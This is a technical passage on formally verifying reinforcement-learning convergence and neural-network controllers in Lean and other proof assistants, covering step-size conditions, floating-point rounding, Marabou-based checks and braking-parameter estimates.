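Both theorems require a finite number of states and actions, fixed transition probabilities and a fixed policy for choosing actions while the algorithm learns. For Q-learning, the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so the theorem doesn't directly cover rewards from a noisy sensor. For linear TD, the update uses the policy's average reward in the current state, not the reward for the action actually taken.

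The chain of states, or of state-action pairs for Q-learning, must be *irreducible*, which means that it can get from any of them to any other. It must also be *aperiodic*, which means that the possible return times to each one have no common factor above 1. A finite irreducible chain visits each one infinitely often with probability one, so a Q-learning policy has to keep trying every action in every state. For a car, that includes accelerating towards an obstacle, unless a safety controller removes that option. Irreducibility also rules out permanent damage. A robot that breaks its arm never returns to the states in which the arm works, so the theorem applies only if someone repairs it.

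The step size must be

αₜ = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with 2/3 < ν < 1

For ν = 0.8, the step size is 0.57 at the first update, 0.025 at the hundredth and 0.000016 at the millionth. The sum of these steps is infinite, so the estimates can move any distance. The sum of their squares is finite, so the accumulated noise converges. These two conditions, called the *Robbins-Monro conditions*, hold whenever 1/2 < ν ≤ 1. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second condition.

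The linear TD theorem assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. If an engineer enters the same feature twice, many weight vectors give identical estimates and w* isn't well defined. In Lean, w* is −A⁻¹b for a matrix A and a vector b. Without the assumption, A could have no inverse. Mathlib would then set A⁻¹ to zero, so w* would be zero and the theorem could fail.

The vector w* need not give accurate values, or even the best values that the features allow. Suppose a process has two states and moves from each to either one with probability 1/2. The first state has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 5.5 and 4.5. The only feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. All the theorem's assumptions hold and w* is about 1.05, so linear TD is guaranteed to converge to the values 1.05 and 2.11. A weight of 2.9 would minimize the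 squared error over the two states, giving values of 2.9 and 5.8.

### Dvoretzky's theorem and a remaining gap

Mathematicians have known since the early 1990s that Q-learning converges, and one way to prove it uses a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky published in 1956. It concerns an estimate Xₙ of an unknown number x*. Each step first moves the estimate to a point Tₙ that may depend on the whole history, and then adds noise. The noise must average zero given the history, and its variances must have a finite sum. Apart from the noise, each step must satisfy

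|Tₙ − x*| ≤ max(aₙ, (1 + bₙ)|Xₙ − x*| − cₙ)

where the numbers aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are non-negative, aₙ tends to zero, the bₙ have a finite sum and the cₙ have an infinite one. In other words, each step either ends within aₙ of the target or makes progress of cₙ, apart from a small overshoot. The estimate then converges to x* with probability one.

Vajjha, Trager and colleagues (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, proved Dvoretzky's theorem in Coq for real-valued estimates. They followed a short 1959 proof by Derman and Sacks and found that it needs an unstated assumption that the functions Tₙ are measurable, which means, roughly, that one can assign probabilities to their values. There are two ways to make this assumption precise, and they proved the theorem for both. They planned to prove the convergence of Q-learning next. Chevallier proved Dvoretzky's theorem in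 Isabelle and defined Q-learning there, but didn't prove that it converges either.

Chevallier thought the remaining step was short, but Zhang disagrees. Dvoretzky's theorem works easily for an older version of Q-learning that counts the visits to each state-action pair separately, so that the tenth visit to a pair always uses the tenth step size, however late it comes. Practitioners rarely keep such counters. If the whole table shares one counter, a pair visited only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would get step sizes with a finite sum, and its entry might stop short of the correct value. An irreducible chain visits every pair often enough to prevent this, but Zhang considers the proof of that far from trivial to formalize. Dvoretzky's theorem also can't handle linear TD, so Zhang chose a method that works for both Q-learning and linear TD.

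### The proof as a noisy contraction

Let w stand for the whole table or the vector of weights. Both updates have the form

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + αₜ(F(wₜ, Yₜ₊₁) − wₜ)

where Yₜ₊₁ is the latest transition. Let f(w) be the average of F(w, Y) over all transitions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the long run. Then

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + αₜ(f(wₜ) − wₜ) + αₜ(F(wₜ, Yₜ₊₁) − f(wₜ))

The middle term pulls w towards the point w* where f(w*) = w*, and the last term is noise.

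For Q-learning, f moves each entry part of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The distance it moves depends on the fraction d of the time that the run spends on that pair. If the largest error in the table is ε, the new error at this pair is at most

(1 − d)ε + dγε = (1 − d(1 − γ))ε

The pair with the smallest d has the weakest bound, so f is a contraction with factor κ = 1 − d(1 − γ) for that d.

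The proof now needs a Lyapunov function, as in control theory, to measure the distance from w*. The largest error in the table seems the natural choice, but it has no gradient where two entries tie for the largest error, and the argument needs a gradient. Zhang uses the p-norm instead, which raises the size of each error to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. For a table with N entries, the p-norm lies between the largest error and N^(1/p) times the largest error. Replacing one by the other therefore costs a factor of up to N^(1/p), and the pull still reduces the distance if

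κN^(1/p) < 1

For 20 state-action pairs and κ = 0.95, the product 20^(1/p)κ is below 1 only when p exceeds ln 20/(−ln 0.95) ≈ 58.4, so the smallest whole number that works is 59. The product is 1.0004 at p = 58 and 0.9995 at p = 59.

The best possible factor for 20 pairs is 0.95, which requires equally frequent visits and a discount factor of 0, so the learner ignores future rewards. With equal visits and γ = 0.9, κ is 0.995 and p must be at least 598. If the rarest pair instead accounts for only one step in a thousand, p must be nearly 30,000. A large p doesn't slow down the algorithm, because p appears only in the proof. For linear TD, p = 2 is enough, so the Lyapunov function is half the ordinary squared distance.

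With zₜ as the value of the Lyapunov function, the pull and the noise combine to give

zₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − C₁αₜ)zₜ + noise + C₂αₜ²

for some constants C₁ and C₂. Unlike a Lyapunov function in control, z can rise at any single step if the noise is unlucky. It falls only on average, apart from the small last term.

### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved in 1971 that such a quantity still converges. Zhang formalized a special case. Suppose that zₙ is never negative and that, given everything up to step n, the expected value of zₙ₊₁ is at most

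(1 − Tₙ)zₙ + CTₙ²

where C is a constant and the positive numbers Tₙ satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Then zₙ tends to zero with probability one.

To see why, we can add to zₙ all the small terms still to come, C(Tₙ² + Tₙ₊₁² + …), which have a finite sum. The expected value of this total falls by at least Tₙzₙ at each step. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is a *supermartingale*, and a standard theorem guarantees that it converges with probability one. The added terms shrink to zero, so zₙ converges too. With probability one, the reductions Tₙzₙ have a finite sum, because the total starts at a finite value and can't become negative. If the limit of zₙ were positive, that sum would be infinite, because the Tₙ have an infinite sum. The limit is therefore zero.

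The Lean code proves that Q-learning and temporal-difference learning converge when each transition is an independent sample from the long-run frequencies and the step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. They converge because, under this sampling, the noise averages zero given the past.

### Dependent samples and anchor times

In a real run, the samples are not independent. If a room is too warm now, it will probably be too warm next minute, so the next few samples come mostly from warm states and the noise doesn't average to zero. Zhang handles this with a technique from his earlier paper with Qian and others. The technique tracks w only at widely spaced *anchor times*. From any starting state, the distribution of an irreducible and aperiodic finite chain approaches the long-run frequencies at a geometric rate, so most samples in a long block between two anchors roughly follow those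 frequencies.

Let β be the sum of the step sizes in a block. The change in w over the block is then the pull, which is proportional to β, plus two kinds of error. One part averages zero given the past, so the Robbins-Siegmund theorem can deal with it. The rest must be no larger than a constant times β². It has two sources:

- w changes during the block while the calculation holds it fixed. It moves by an amount proportional to β, which affects steps that add up to β, so this error is proportional to β².
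- The chain needs some time to forget its state at the anchor. This error is proportional to the step size α at the start of the block, because the effect fades geometrically.

So α must be at most a constant times β², which means β must be at least of order √α. The Robbins-Siegmund theorem also requires the sum of β² over all the blocks to be finite.

These two requirements produce the limit of 2/3. At time t, α is about t^(−ν), so β must be about t^(−ν/2), and the block needs about t^(ν/2) steps. With ν = 0.8, a block near the millionth step is about 250 steps long. Each block adds β², or about t^(−ν), to the sum, which averages to about t^(−3ν/2) per step. The sum of these averages over all t is finite only if 3ν/2 > 1, so ν must be greater than 2/3. Longer blocks would only make the sum larger.

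Once w converges at the anchors, it also converges between them, because β tends to zero and w can't move far within a block.

The Robbins-Monro conditions hold for exponents down to 1/2, and older proofs that compare Q-learning with a differential equation cover that range too, so the 2/3 limit comes from the proof method rather than from Q-learning itself. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, have since removed the limit with a method that needs no anchors. For each current state, they sum the amounts by which future samples are expected to exceed their long-run average, and add the total to the Lyapunov function as a correction. When the room is warm, the correction already accounts for the warm samples expected to follow, so the main effect of the dependence between samples cancels.

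Their method also gives faster rates. For ν = 0.8, the anchor method shows that the squared error eventually falls faster than n^(−c) for any c below 0.2, and the new method raises that limit to 0.6. Zhang's code page, *RL Theory in Lean*, lists none of these rates among its main results, which establish convergence without a rate.

### What the formalization gained and what it cost

Zhang's case for formal proof rests partly on errors in published work. Besides the flawed actor-critic result, he cites a peer-reviewed paper on learning with average rewards whose main proof other researchers later showed to be invalid. The second edition of Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation also fixes a major gap in the first.

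However, Zhang's formalization doesn't check the proofs based on differential equations, which he considers especially prone to error. Mathlib has too little material on differential equations to formalize those proofs easily, so he used the Robbins-Siegmund theorem instead. His work confirms two theorems that experts already believed, and he reports no mistake in the proofs he follows. By Chevallier's reasoning, a formalization that uses a different proof is less likely to find mistakes in the old one.

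The Lean version states details that papers on reinforcement learning leave out. To assign probabilities to infinite runs, it first constructs a probability space for them using the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. It then shows that every function in the proof is measurable and has a finite expectation. Zhang knows of no earlier paper on reinforcement learning theory that does all of this. With finitely many states, these conditions probably always hold, but he expects some published results for infinite state spaces to need extra assumptions.

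Prytula's self-published project, described in *Lean Formalization Structure*, uses Lean to prove results about actor-critic learning, in which one component adjusts the policy while another evaluates it. Formalizing the proof showed that some constants in one criterion fail when the system has only one state. A paper proof can overlook this small case, and the Lean theorem treats it separately. The results concern the averaged equations of motion, not the noisy algorithm.

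Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and completed the project in three months of part-time work. The hardest part was conditional expectation. In a Markov chain, the expected value of a quantity several steps later, given the current state, is the sum of its value in each state multiplied by the probability of being there. Proving this standard formula in Lean took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Mathlib defines conditional expectation abstractly, and the Ionescu-Tulcea construction allows for processes that depend on their whole history, so the proof had to connect both to the formula.

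Gemini and ChatGPT helped by explaining Lean, finding lemmas and proving some small ones. Zhang judged in November 2025 that language models couldn't have done the project with little or no human help, mainly because they couldn't reliably turn informal theorems into formal statements.

### Convergence after a million updates

The theorems concern the limit of an infinite run, and a machine may be far from that limit for its whole working life. For example, a thermostat with five temperature bands and four radiator settings has 20 state-action pairs. If every reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, every correct value is 10. Suppose the table starts at 0, the run visits all pairs equally often, and ν = 0.8. After a million updates, or nearly two years at one a minute, the entries reach only about 3. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 200 billion updates, or 400,000 years.

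For step sizes of 1/(n + 1), the theorem of Liu and colleagues shows that the squared error falls faster than n^(−c) for any c below 2(1 − κ), which is 0.01 for this thermostat. At a rate of n^(−0.01), reducing the squared error by a factor of ten would take about 10¹⁰⁰ updates. Multiplying every step size by 100 raises the limit on c to 1, but the bound still contains a constant that depends on the run, so it doesn't give the error after a particular number of updates.

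The policy can be good long before the values are accurate. The usual policy chooses the action with the highest table entry in each state. If the best action in each state is better than the next best by at least some gap, this policy is optimal once every error is below half that gap. Any run that converges reaches this point after finitely many steps, and the policy stays optimal from then on, but the theorem does not bound the number of steps.

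The learner also doesn't use this policy while it learns, because the theorem requires a fixed policy throughout. A thermostat that chose its settings at random on the first day would still choose them at random a year later, though most people would want it to favour the settings that have worked best so far. Zhang expects that covering learners that do this would require major changes to his framework, because the state probabilities would then change along with the estimates.

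A finite problem can also be hopeless because it has too many states. Chevallier proved in Isabelle that a small game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which a player tries to trap a creature that leaves lava, is a finite Markov decision process. His definition allows about 10³⁴ states because any set of squares may contain lava. Many of these states can't occur in play, but a learner could never visit all the others even once, let alone infinitely often.

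*On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) cites an estimate of 1 to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines of commercial code as a reason to verify learning programs. Even a program without bugs may fail to converge, because Zhang's theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round them. If the thermostat stores its table in single precision, with about seven significant digits, the entries stop at about 6 after some 60 million updates, well short of 10. By then, each correction is less than half the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, so rounding removes it.

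### Changes, neural networks and rewards

The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards never change, and the shrinking step size depends on that assumption. If someone replaces the radiator after a million updates and some setting now earns a different reward, the learner needs more than a million further updates to correct half the resulting error, even if only immediate rewards count. A constant step size would let the learner adapt much faster, but the table would keep fluctuating and the theorem wouldn't apply.

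The Q-learning theorem applies to a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Large applications estimate the values with a neural network, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Even replacing the table with a weighted sum of features makes the problem much harder. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weights then approach a bounded set, but they may keep moving within it, whereas Zhang's table settles on the correct values.

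Finally, the values learned in the limit are correct only for the reward the engineer wrote down. Suppose the car from the braking example makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and its distance and speed are divided into finitely many levels. It earns 1 point for each full cycle at 20 m/s and loses 20 points for a collision. It is 33.3 m from the obstacle, just far enough to stop. If it drives on, it earns 16 points and then loses 20, so braking, which earns nothing, looks better.

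With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the 16 points are worth 8.1 and the later collision subtracts only 3.7. If rewards end when the car stops or crashes, driving on is worth 4.4 points more than braking. If the other assumptions also hold, Q-learning converges with probability one to values that rank hitting the obstacle above braking.

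## Neural-network controllers and the code that runs them

In the braking theorem, the distance and the threshold are exact real numbers. The car's computer rounds each number to fit a fixed number of bits, so it runs a slightly different policy from the one in the proof. This part of the implementation gap affects a one-line rule as well as a neural network with millions of weights.

### When rounding reverses a comparison

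At 20 m/s, the exact threshold of the braking rule is 36.0133… m. Suppose the computer calculates this threshold accurately but stores it as a 16-bit floating-point number, a format common in neural networks. Between 32 and 64, these numbers are 1/32 apart, and the nearest one to the threshold is 36. A car exactly 36 m from the obstacle then passes the test and accelerates, although the exact rule would make it brake. If the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 0.4 m/s.

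The result also depends on when the computer rounds. If it rounds to 16 bits after every operation, the threshold at 20 m/s is 36.03 m, which is slightly too cautious. At 18 m/s the threshold is 29.406 m instead of 29.413 m, which is again too short.

Near 36 metres, adjacent 32-bit numbers are about 4 micrometres apart. A driver would not notice a difference that small, but it can still make `hu`, the theorem's hypothesis about the controller, false at the threshold. If someone proves that rounding never lowers the threshold by more than r metres, the controller can compensate by requiring an extra r metres before it accelerates.

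Floating-point arithmetic also includes values that aren't numbers. Dividing zero by zero gives NaN ("not a number"), and every "less than" or "at least" comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a faulty camera driver returns NaN as the distance. A program with the rule "if the distance is at least the threshold, accelerate, otherwise brake" will brake, but one with the rule "if the distance is less than the threshold, brake, otherwise accelerate" will accelerate. The two rules are equivalent for real numbers, so a proof about real numbers applies equally to both programs, including the one that accelerates on NaN.

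### One network, several kinds of number

A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Engineers usually train a network in a Python library such as PyTorch, export it to a file and give the file to a verification program. Each conversion can change the network, for example by padding the edges of an image differently. If that happens, the proof applies to a different network from the one in use.

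George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, avoid part of this problem by defining the network once, in Lean. Their software turns the definition into a graph of operations, and the user chooses what kind of number flows through it. With real numbers, the graph is an ordinary mathematical function. With intervals, it gives bounds on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. Two further choices describe 32-bit arithmetic:

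- `IEEE32Exec` reproduces the arithmetic bit by bit, including NaN and infinities. Lean can run it.
- `FP32` computes each operation on real numbers and then rounds the result to the nearest 32-bit value. It leaves out NaN and infinities, which makes theorems about accumulated error easier to prove.

A theorem shows that, as long as no NaN, infinity or overflow occurs, each basic operation in `IEEE32Exec` gives exactly the rounded real result. One can therefore prove an error bound in the simpler model and apply it to the bit-level one. For each operation, a lemma bounds the output error given the input error, and an induction over the graph then bounds the error in the graph's final output.

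The order of operations also affects the result. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, according to the TorchLean documentation. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. For this reason, TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* states its theorems about sums for one fixed order. Graphics cards often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two runs.

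### What Lean's kernel knows about its own floats

Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but George and colleagues couldn't prove theorems about them. Lean's kernel checks a claim about a function by using the function's definition, and floating-point addition had none, only a name attached to compiled code. A compiled Lean program could add 0.5 and 0.5 and print 1, but the kernel couldn't confirm the result. According to an older edition of Lean's reference manual, the kernel could neither compute with floating-point numbers nor reason about them without extra axioms.

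This has partly changed. In the newer manual, Lean's 64-bit floating-point type has a logical model built on 64-bit integers. Some operations are defined in terms of this model, while others are still opaque to the kernel. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, cites these models as part of Lean 4.34.0. Even when an operation has a definition, the compiled program uses the processor's arithmetic, so a reader has to trust that it matches the definition.

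*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) lists three other Lean libraries released in 2026. Tunnell's FP has error bounds for sums and dot products, the operations that make up most of a network layer. FLoPS covers the narrow formats that machine learning increasingly uses, and FloatLib covers those and many others. Rounding is much coarser in narrow formats. For example, a format with four bits of precision has no number between 36 and 40.

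George and colleagues set out what each choice of number asks a reader to trust:

| Numbers | Purpose | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reals | Theorems and derivatives | That the result carries over to rounded arithmetic |
| Intervals and linear bounds | Bounds on outputs | Any rule that nobody has yet proved |
| `FP32` and its generalization `NF` | Theorems about rounding error | That the device rounds in the same way |
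| `IEEE32Exec` | Running a network with exact 32-bit behaviour | That the hardware matches it |
| Arb/FLINT, an external library | Tight bounds on functions such as the exponential | The library |
| Lean's own `Float32` | Fast runs | Lean's runtime |
| CUDA code for graphics cards | Faster runs | The code, its libraries and the card |

The exponential and similar functions need special treatment because the standard for floating-point arithmetic largely leaves them to software libraries, so two computers that both follow it can compute different values for the same network.

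A theorem about a deployed network can include the hypothesis that the processor's arithmetic matches `IEEE32Exec`, named `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`. This is an environment contract for the computer, and the paper doesn't prove that any real processor satisfies it. Whether it holds depends on details such as whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice.

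### Bounding what a network can do

Verifying a network controller means bounding its output for every input in some region. The thermostat's policy u = −3x, written as a small network, shows the difficulty:

u = 3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x)

The task is to prove that an error x between −2 and 2 stays in that range after one minute, when it becomes x + 0.5u. The true answer is −0.5x, which lies between −1 and 1.

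*Interval bound propagation* computes a lower and an upper limit for each quantity in turn. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 2, so u lies between −6 and 6, and the next error lies between −5 and 5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it includes the case where the room is 2 degrees too warm and the radiator gives off 6 extra units of heat, which never happens under this policy.

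A method called CROWN keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input, using straight lines. For x between −2 and 2, ReLU(x) lies below the line x/2 + 1 and above the line αx, for any α from 0 to 1. The bound on the next error depends on the choice of α:

| Method | Bound on the next error |
|---|---|
| Intervals | ±5 |
| Lines with α = 1/2 | ±2.5 |
| Lines with α = 0 | ±2 |
| Lines with α = 1/6 | ±1.5 |
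| Lines, with positive and negative x treated separately | ±1 |

The proof fails with α = 1/2, even though the controller is fine, and succeeds with α = 0 but leaves no margin for rounding. An external program can search for a good α, as it can for a Lyapunov function, and TorchLean can recompute the resulting bounds in Lean.

George and colleagues tried these methods on 30 benchmark problems about networks that recognize handwritten digits. The interval method proved none, and CROWN in Lean proved 6. An external optimizer proved 13, but its results count as checked only after Lean has replayed them.

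In the paper, "checked" means that a Lean program ran and accepted the bounds, whereas "proved" means that there is a Lean theorem. For these benchmarks, the program used Lean's ordinary 64-bit floats, so the six results depend on arithmetic that the kernel did not verify.

### The neural-controller experiment

In the paper's control experiment, an external program trains a neural controller together with a neural Lyapunov function V. A second stage searches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adjusts the networks. To certify the result, one divides the region of states into boxes and checks that V is non-negative and falls at some minimum rate on each box. A box that contains the resting point can't pass, so this check, like many earlier tools, has to leave out a small region around that point.

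George and colleagues compared the second stage in Python and in TorchLean, starting from the same trained weights and examining ten candidate states. In such searches, a positive loss usually marks a violation. Python took about 0.015 seconds and found a positive loss at 9 of the 10 states. TorchLean with `IEEE32Exec` took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long, and found a positive loss at 7. The paper doesn't establish whether the arithmetic caused the difference.

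TorchLean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box of states. If a positive loss means a violation, this bound doesn't rule violations out. The description doesn't identify the plant or the region of states, so the experiment demonstrates a workflow but isn't evidence that a neural controller keeps any particular machine stable.

`IEEE32Exec` is too slow for a controller that has to act every few milliseconds, but it is likely to be useful to engineers as a reference for testing a processor's results.

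### Keeping the network outside the prover

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that realistic networks are too large for a proof assistant. A trained network may have millions of weights, and earlier attempts to put one inside a prover scaled poorly and supported only three kinds of operation. The paper's software, Vehicle, uses Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check that the network has some property, and a proof assistant to show that the whole system is safe with any controller that has this property.

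Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind. A sensor measures its distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the present reading s and the previous reading s⁻, and outputs a change in velocity u. The property that Marabou has to check is

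|u + 2s − s⁻| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25

Why this is enough takes only a few lines of algebra. Let p and p⁻ be the present and previous positions. The car's velocity and the wind together moved it by p − p⁻ in the last step. If the wind now changes by d, the next position is

p + (p − p⁻) + u + d

The readings are s = p + e and s⁻ = p⁻ + e⁻, where e and e⁻ are the sensor errors. Let δ stand for u + 2s − s⁻, the network's deviation from the ideal rule u = −2s + s⁻. Substituting for u cancels both positions and leaves

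−2e + e⁻ + δ + d

The size of this is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. The next reading is therefore within 3.25, so the property applies again. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, it stays within 3 units of the line forever.

Sensor error, network deviation and rounding all count toward the same limit. A sensor error of up to 0.3 would use 0.9 units instead of 0.75, so the network could deviate by only 1.1. With the original sensor error, if Marabou can verify that the deviation stays below 1.2, the remaining 0.05 is available for the difference between the network Marabou analysed and the one on the device.

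### What the join takes on trust

The proof assistant does not check Marabou's reasoning. In the Rocq and Imandra versions, the network is a function with a hidden definition, and its property is an axiom. The Isabelle version states the property as an assumption of the theory. In Agda, a macro calls Vehicle to look up the stored result. A reader therefore has to trust both Marabou and Vehicle, which translates one specification into queries for Marabou and statements for the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between the translations unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

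Someone might also retrain the network after the check. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can store a fingerprint of the network file and detect that the file has changed. The Isabelle and Imandra versions lack this feature, so a theorem about the old network would stay in place after the network was replaced.

Vehicle supports these four provers but not Lean. Adding a prover requires a supporting library and a translator. Each existing translator is under 1,000 lines, so adding Lean seems feasible. It would be best to state the network's property as a hypothesis, which anyone reading the theorem can see. If it were an axiom, a reader would have to run `#print axioms` to find it.

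Daggitt and colleagues expect that solvers will increasingly produce proofs that a proof assistant can check, which would remove the need to trust Marabou. Until then, people who use strong solvers through Vehicle, their method, have to trust the solvers' results. TorchLean can recheck bounds, but it proves fewer properties without outside help.

### A dosing device that could do nothing

The paper's second example runs in continuous time. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin based on a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety theorem, proved in about 1,200 lines of Rocq, is that the concentration never exceeds a fixed limit.

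After each dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then decays. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least the time to the peak, so that all earlier doses are wearing off when a new one is given. Marabou then only has to check that the present concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit. Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons that passes this check. To their knowledge, their proof is the first in a general-purpose proof assistant that a neural controller keeps a continuous system safe for all time.

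The specification covers only overdoses. It requires doses to be non-negative and the limit to hold, so a network that never gives any drug would also satisfy it. A hospital would need a second theorem about the minimum concentration.

Marabou checked the contract only for ages from 18 to 89 and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, so the check doesn't cover a patient with a fever of 41. The model treats the body as a single volume of blood with fixed rates of absorption and elimination, and in the proof the network receives the concentration that this model calculates. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an error in a blood test, or a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly than the model assumes.

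### From the program to the machine

A verified network with verified arithmetic still has to run at the right times. Many proofs assume that the controller acts continuously, but a computer acts in steps. The equation ẋ = −rx, one of the examples in Doll and Shames's library, is stable for every positive r. If a computer measures x, applies the input −rx and holds it for h seconds, x becomes (1 − rh)x. With r = 3 and h = 1, x doubles in size and changes sign at every step. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) studies how robot controller code shared on GitHub handles this conversion to steps, along with the code's safeguards and testing.

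Late commands can be worse than inaccurate ones. Suppose the car in the crosswind has perfect sensors and a network that follows the ideal rule exactly. After a single wind change of 1 unit, the car moves 1 unit off the centre line and returns to it at the next step. If every command takes effect one step late, the car's positions are instead 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7, so by the fifth step it is far outside the theorem's 3-unit limit. Marabou's result and the algebra are still correct, but neither describes a car with this delay. By contrast, a steering motor that delivers each change in velocity with an error of up to 0.1 takes only 0.1 from the error budget.

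The braking theorem accounts for delays with τ. Lean can prove what follows if τ is at most 0.1 seconds, but to check that it is, someone has to time the program on its actual processor, alongside everything else that runs there.

Lean also translates programs into C, which a C compiler turns into machine code. A proof about the Lean program holds for the machine code only if both steps preserve the program's meaning and the Lean runtime works correctly. Doll and Shames see verified embedded controllers as a direction for CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, but don't present one.

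### A balancing robot programmed in Lean

The software company Galois used a Lean program to control a physical robot soon after the first pre-release of Lean 4. Its undated post *Real-time Robotics Control in the Lean Language* describes a $90 two-wheeled robot that falls over unless its motors react quickly. Lean's runtime was too large for the robot's small Arduino computer, so the team ran the program on a Raspberry Pi and sent commands to the robot over Bluetooth.

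The team translated the robot's existing control code from C into Lean by hand. Every 5 milliseconds, the Lean program combined the motion sensors' readings to estimate the robot's tilt and calculated a motor speed from that estimate. Other code read the sensors, drove the motors and handled the Bluetooth connection.

At first the robot didn't balance properly. It worked after the team reduced the Bluetooth delay, fixed a bug in Lean they had found along the way, and made some other changes. If the robot behaves like an upright pendulum 10 cm long, a fall already under way grows by about 5% in 5 milliseconds and about 64% in 50, so a slow connection could easily matter.

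According to its post, Galois had not proved this controller correct but hoped to do so later. The experiment showed that a Lean program could be fast enough to balance a robot, though much of the surrounding software was outside Lean. A stability proof would have needed a model of the robot and explicit assumptions about its surroundings, but the team didn't have to write down either one to get the controller working.

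### Trials on real machines

Searches of arXiv found no trial from 2025 or 2026 in which a controller or monitor with a Lean proof ran on a physical robot, vehicle or drone. These searches would miss trials that were published only elsewhere or that companies kept private.

The closest published case, *ScenicProver* (2025), considers a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind and must keep a set distance from the wall and the ground. Lean proofs cover the controllers and a median filter, which reduces the effect of stray sensor readings. Together with assumptions about the other components, these proofs imply that the drone stays in its corridor whenever conditions are within rated limits. Outside those limits, the evidence comes from simulated flights. The simulator models wind as disturbances to the position estimates and to how closely the drone follows its commands.

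Code verified with tools other than Lean has flown on drones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool called CopilotVerifier proved that the monitors' generated C code was correct. The case for letting the monitors fly also included evidence from randomized tests that they wouldn't crash, and evidence from randomized tests and measurements that they used limited time and memory.

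## Estimating the assumed numbers from data

The braking theorem holds for every positive b, so somebody has to choose the b that the car's program uses. The same is true of the radiator's strength, the gains in the small-gain theorem and the limit on the crosswind. Engineers take such numbers from physics, regulations, data sheets, tests and estimates based on recorded data.

### Physics and regulations

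Physics relates the assumed numbers to one another. On a level road, tyres can slow a car by at most μg, where g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. With μ = 0.7, the limit is 6.9 m/s². On a 10% downhill slope, gravity reduces it to 5.9 m/s². Bends also reduce it, because turning the car uses part of the friction. None of these formulas gives μ. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that an average over a kilometre of road isn't enough, because braking depends on the friction under each tyre during the stop.

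Regulations give minimum values. UN Regulation 13-H, which the European Union publishes in its law database EUR-Lex, sets them for new car models. The European Union's *Directive 2014/45/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets them for periodic inspections, as a braking force of at least 58% of the weight for cars first registered after 1 January 2012. The last column below puts each value into the braking rule at 20 m/s, with a = 2 and τ = 0.1:

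| Source of b | b (m/s²) | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| New model, cold brakes | 6.43 | 33.7 m |
| Periodic inspection | 5.69 | 37.9 m |
| New model, anti-lock function failed | 5.15 | 41.6 m |
| New model, hot brakes | 4.82 | 44.3 m |

A car can therefore pass its inspection and still violate a contract with b = 6.

The first value, 6.43 m/s², is a mean, but the theorem assumes a deceleration of at least b in every cycle of braking. An engineer who used 6.43 m/s² as b in the contract would therefore have the wrong number, even though the theorem is correct. In the cold-brake test, the regulation allows a car 70 m to stop from 100 km/h. A car that braked at 6.43 m/s² from the first instant would need only 60 m, so the limit leaves 10 m for the brakes to build up force. The constant deceleration that stops a car in 70 m is 5.5 m/s².

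### What recorded data can determine

System identification is the estimation of models from measurements. Mejari and colleagues begin with the simplest case, an output y = φθ, where the input φ is known and the number θ is unknown. For the thermostat, φ is the extra heat in one minute, y is the resulting rise in temperature and θ is the radiator's strength. Mejari and colleagues prove in Lean that one measurement determines θ if and only if φ ≠ 0. If φ is zero, the values θ = 0 and θ = 1 give the same output. If φ is not zero, dividing y by φ gives θ. The condition φ ≠ 0 is the smallest example of *persistent excitation*, the requirement that the input vary enough to reveal the unknown numbers.

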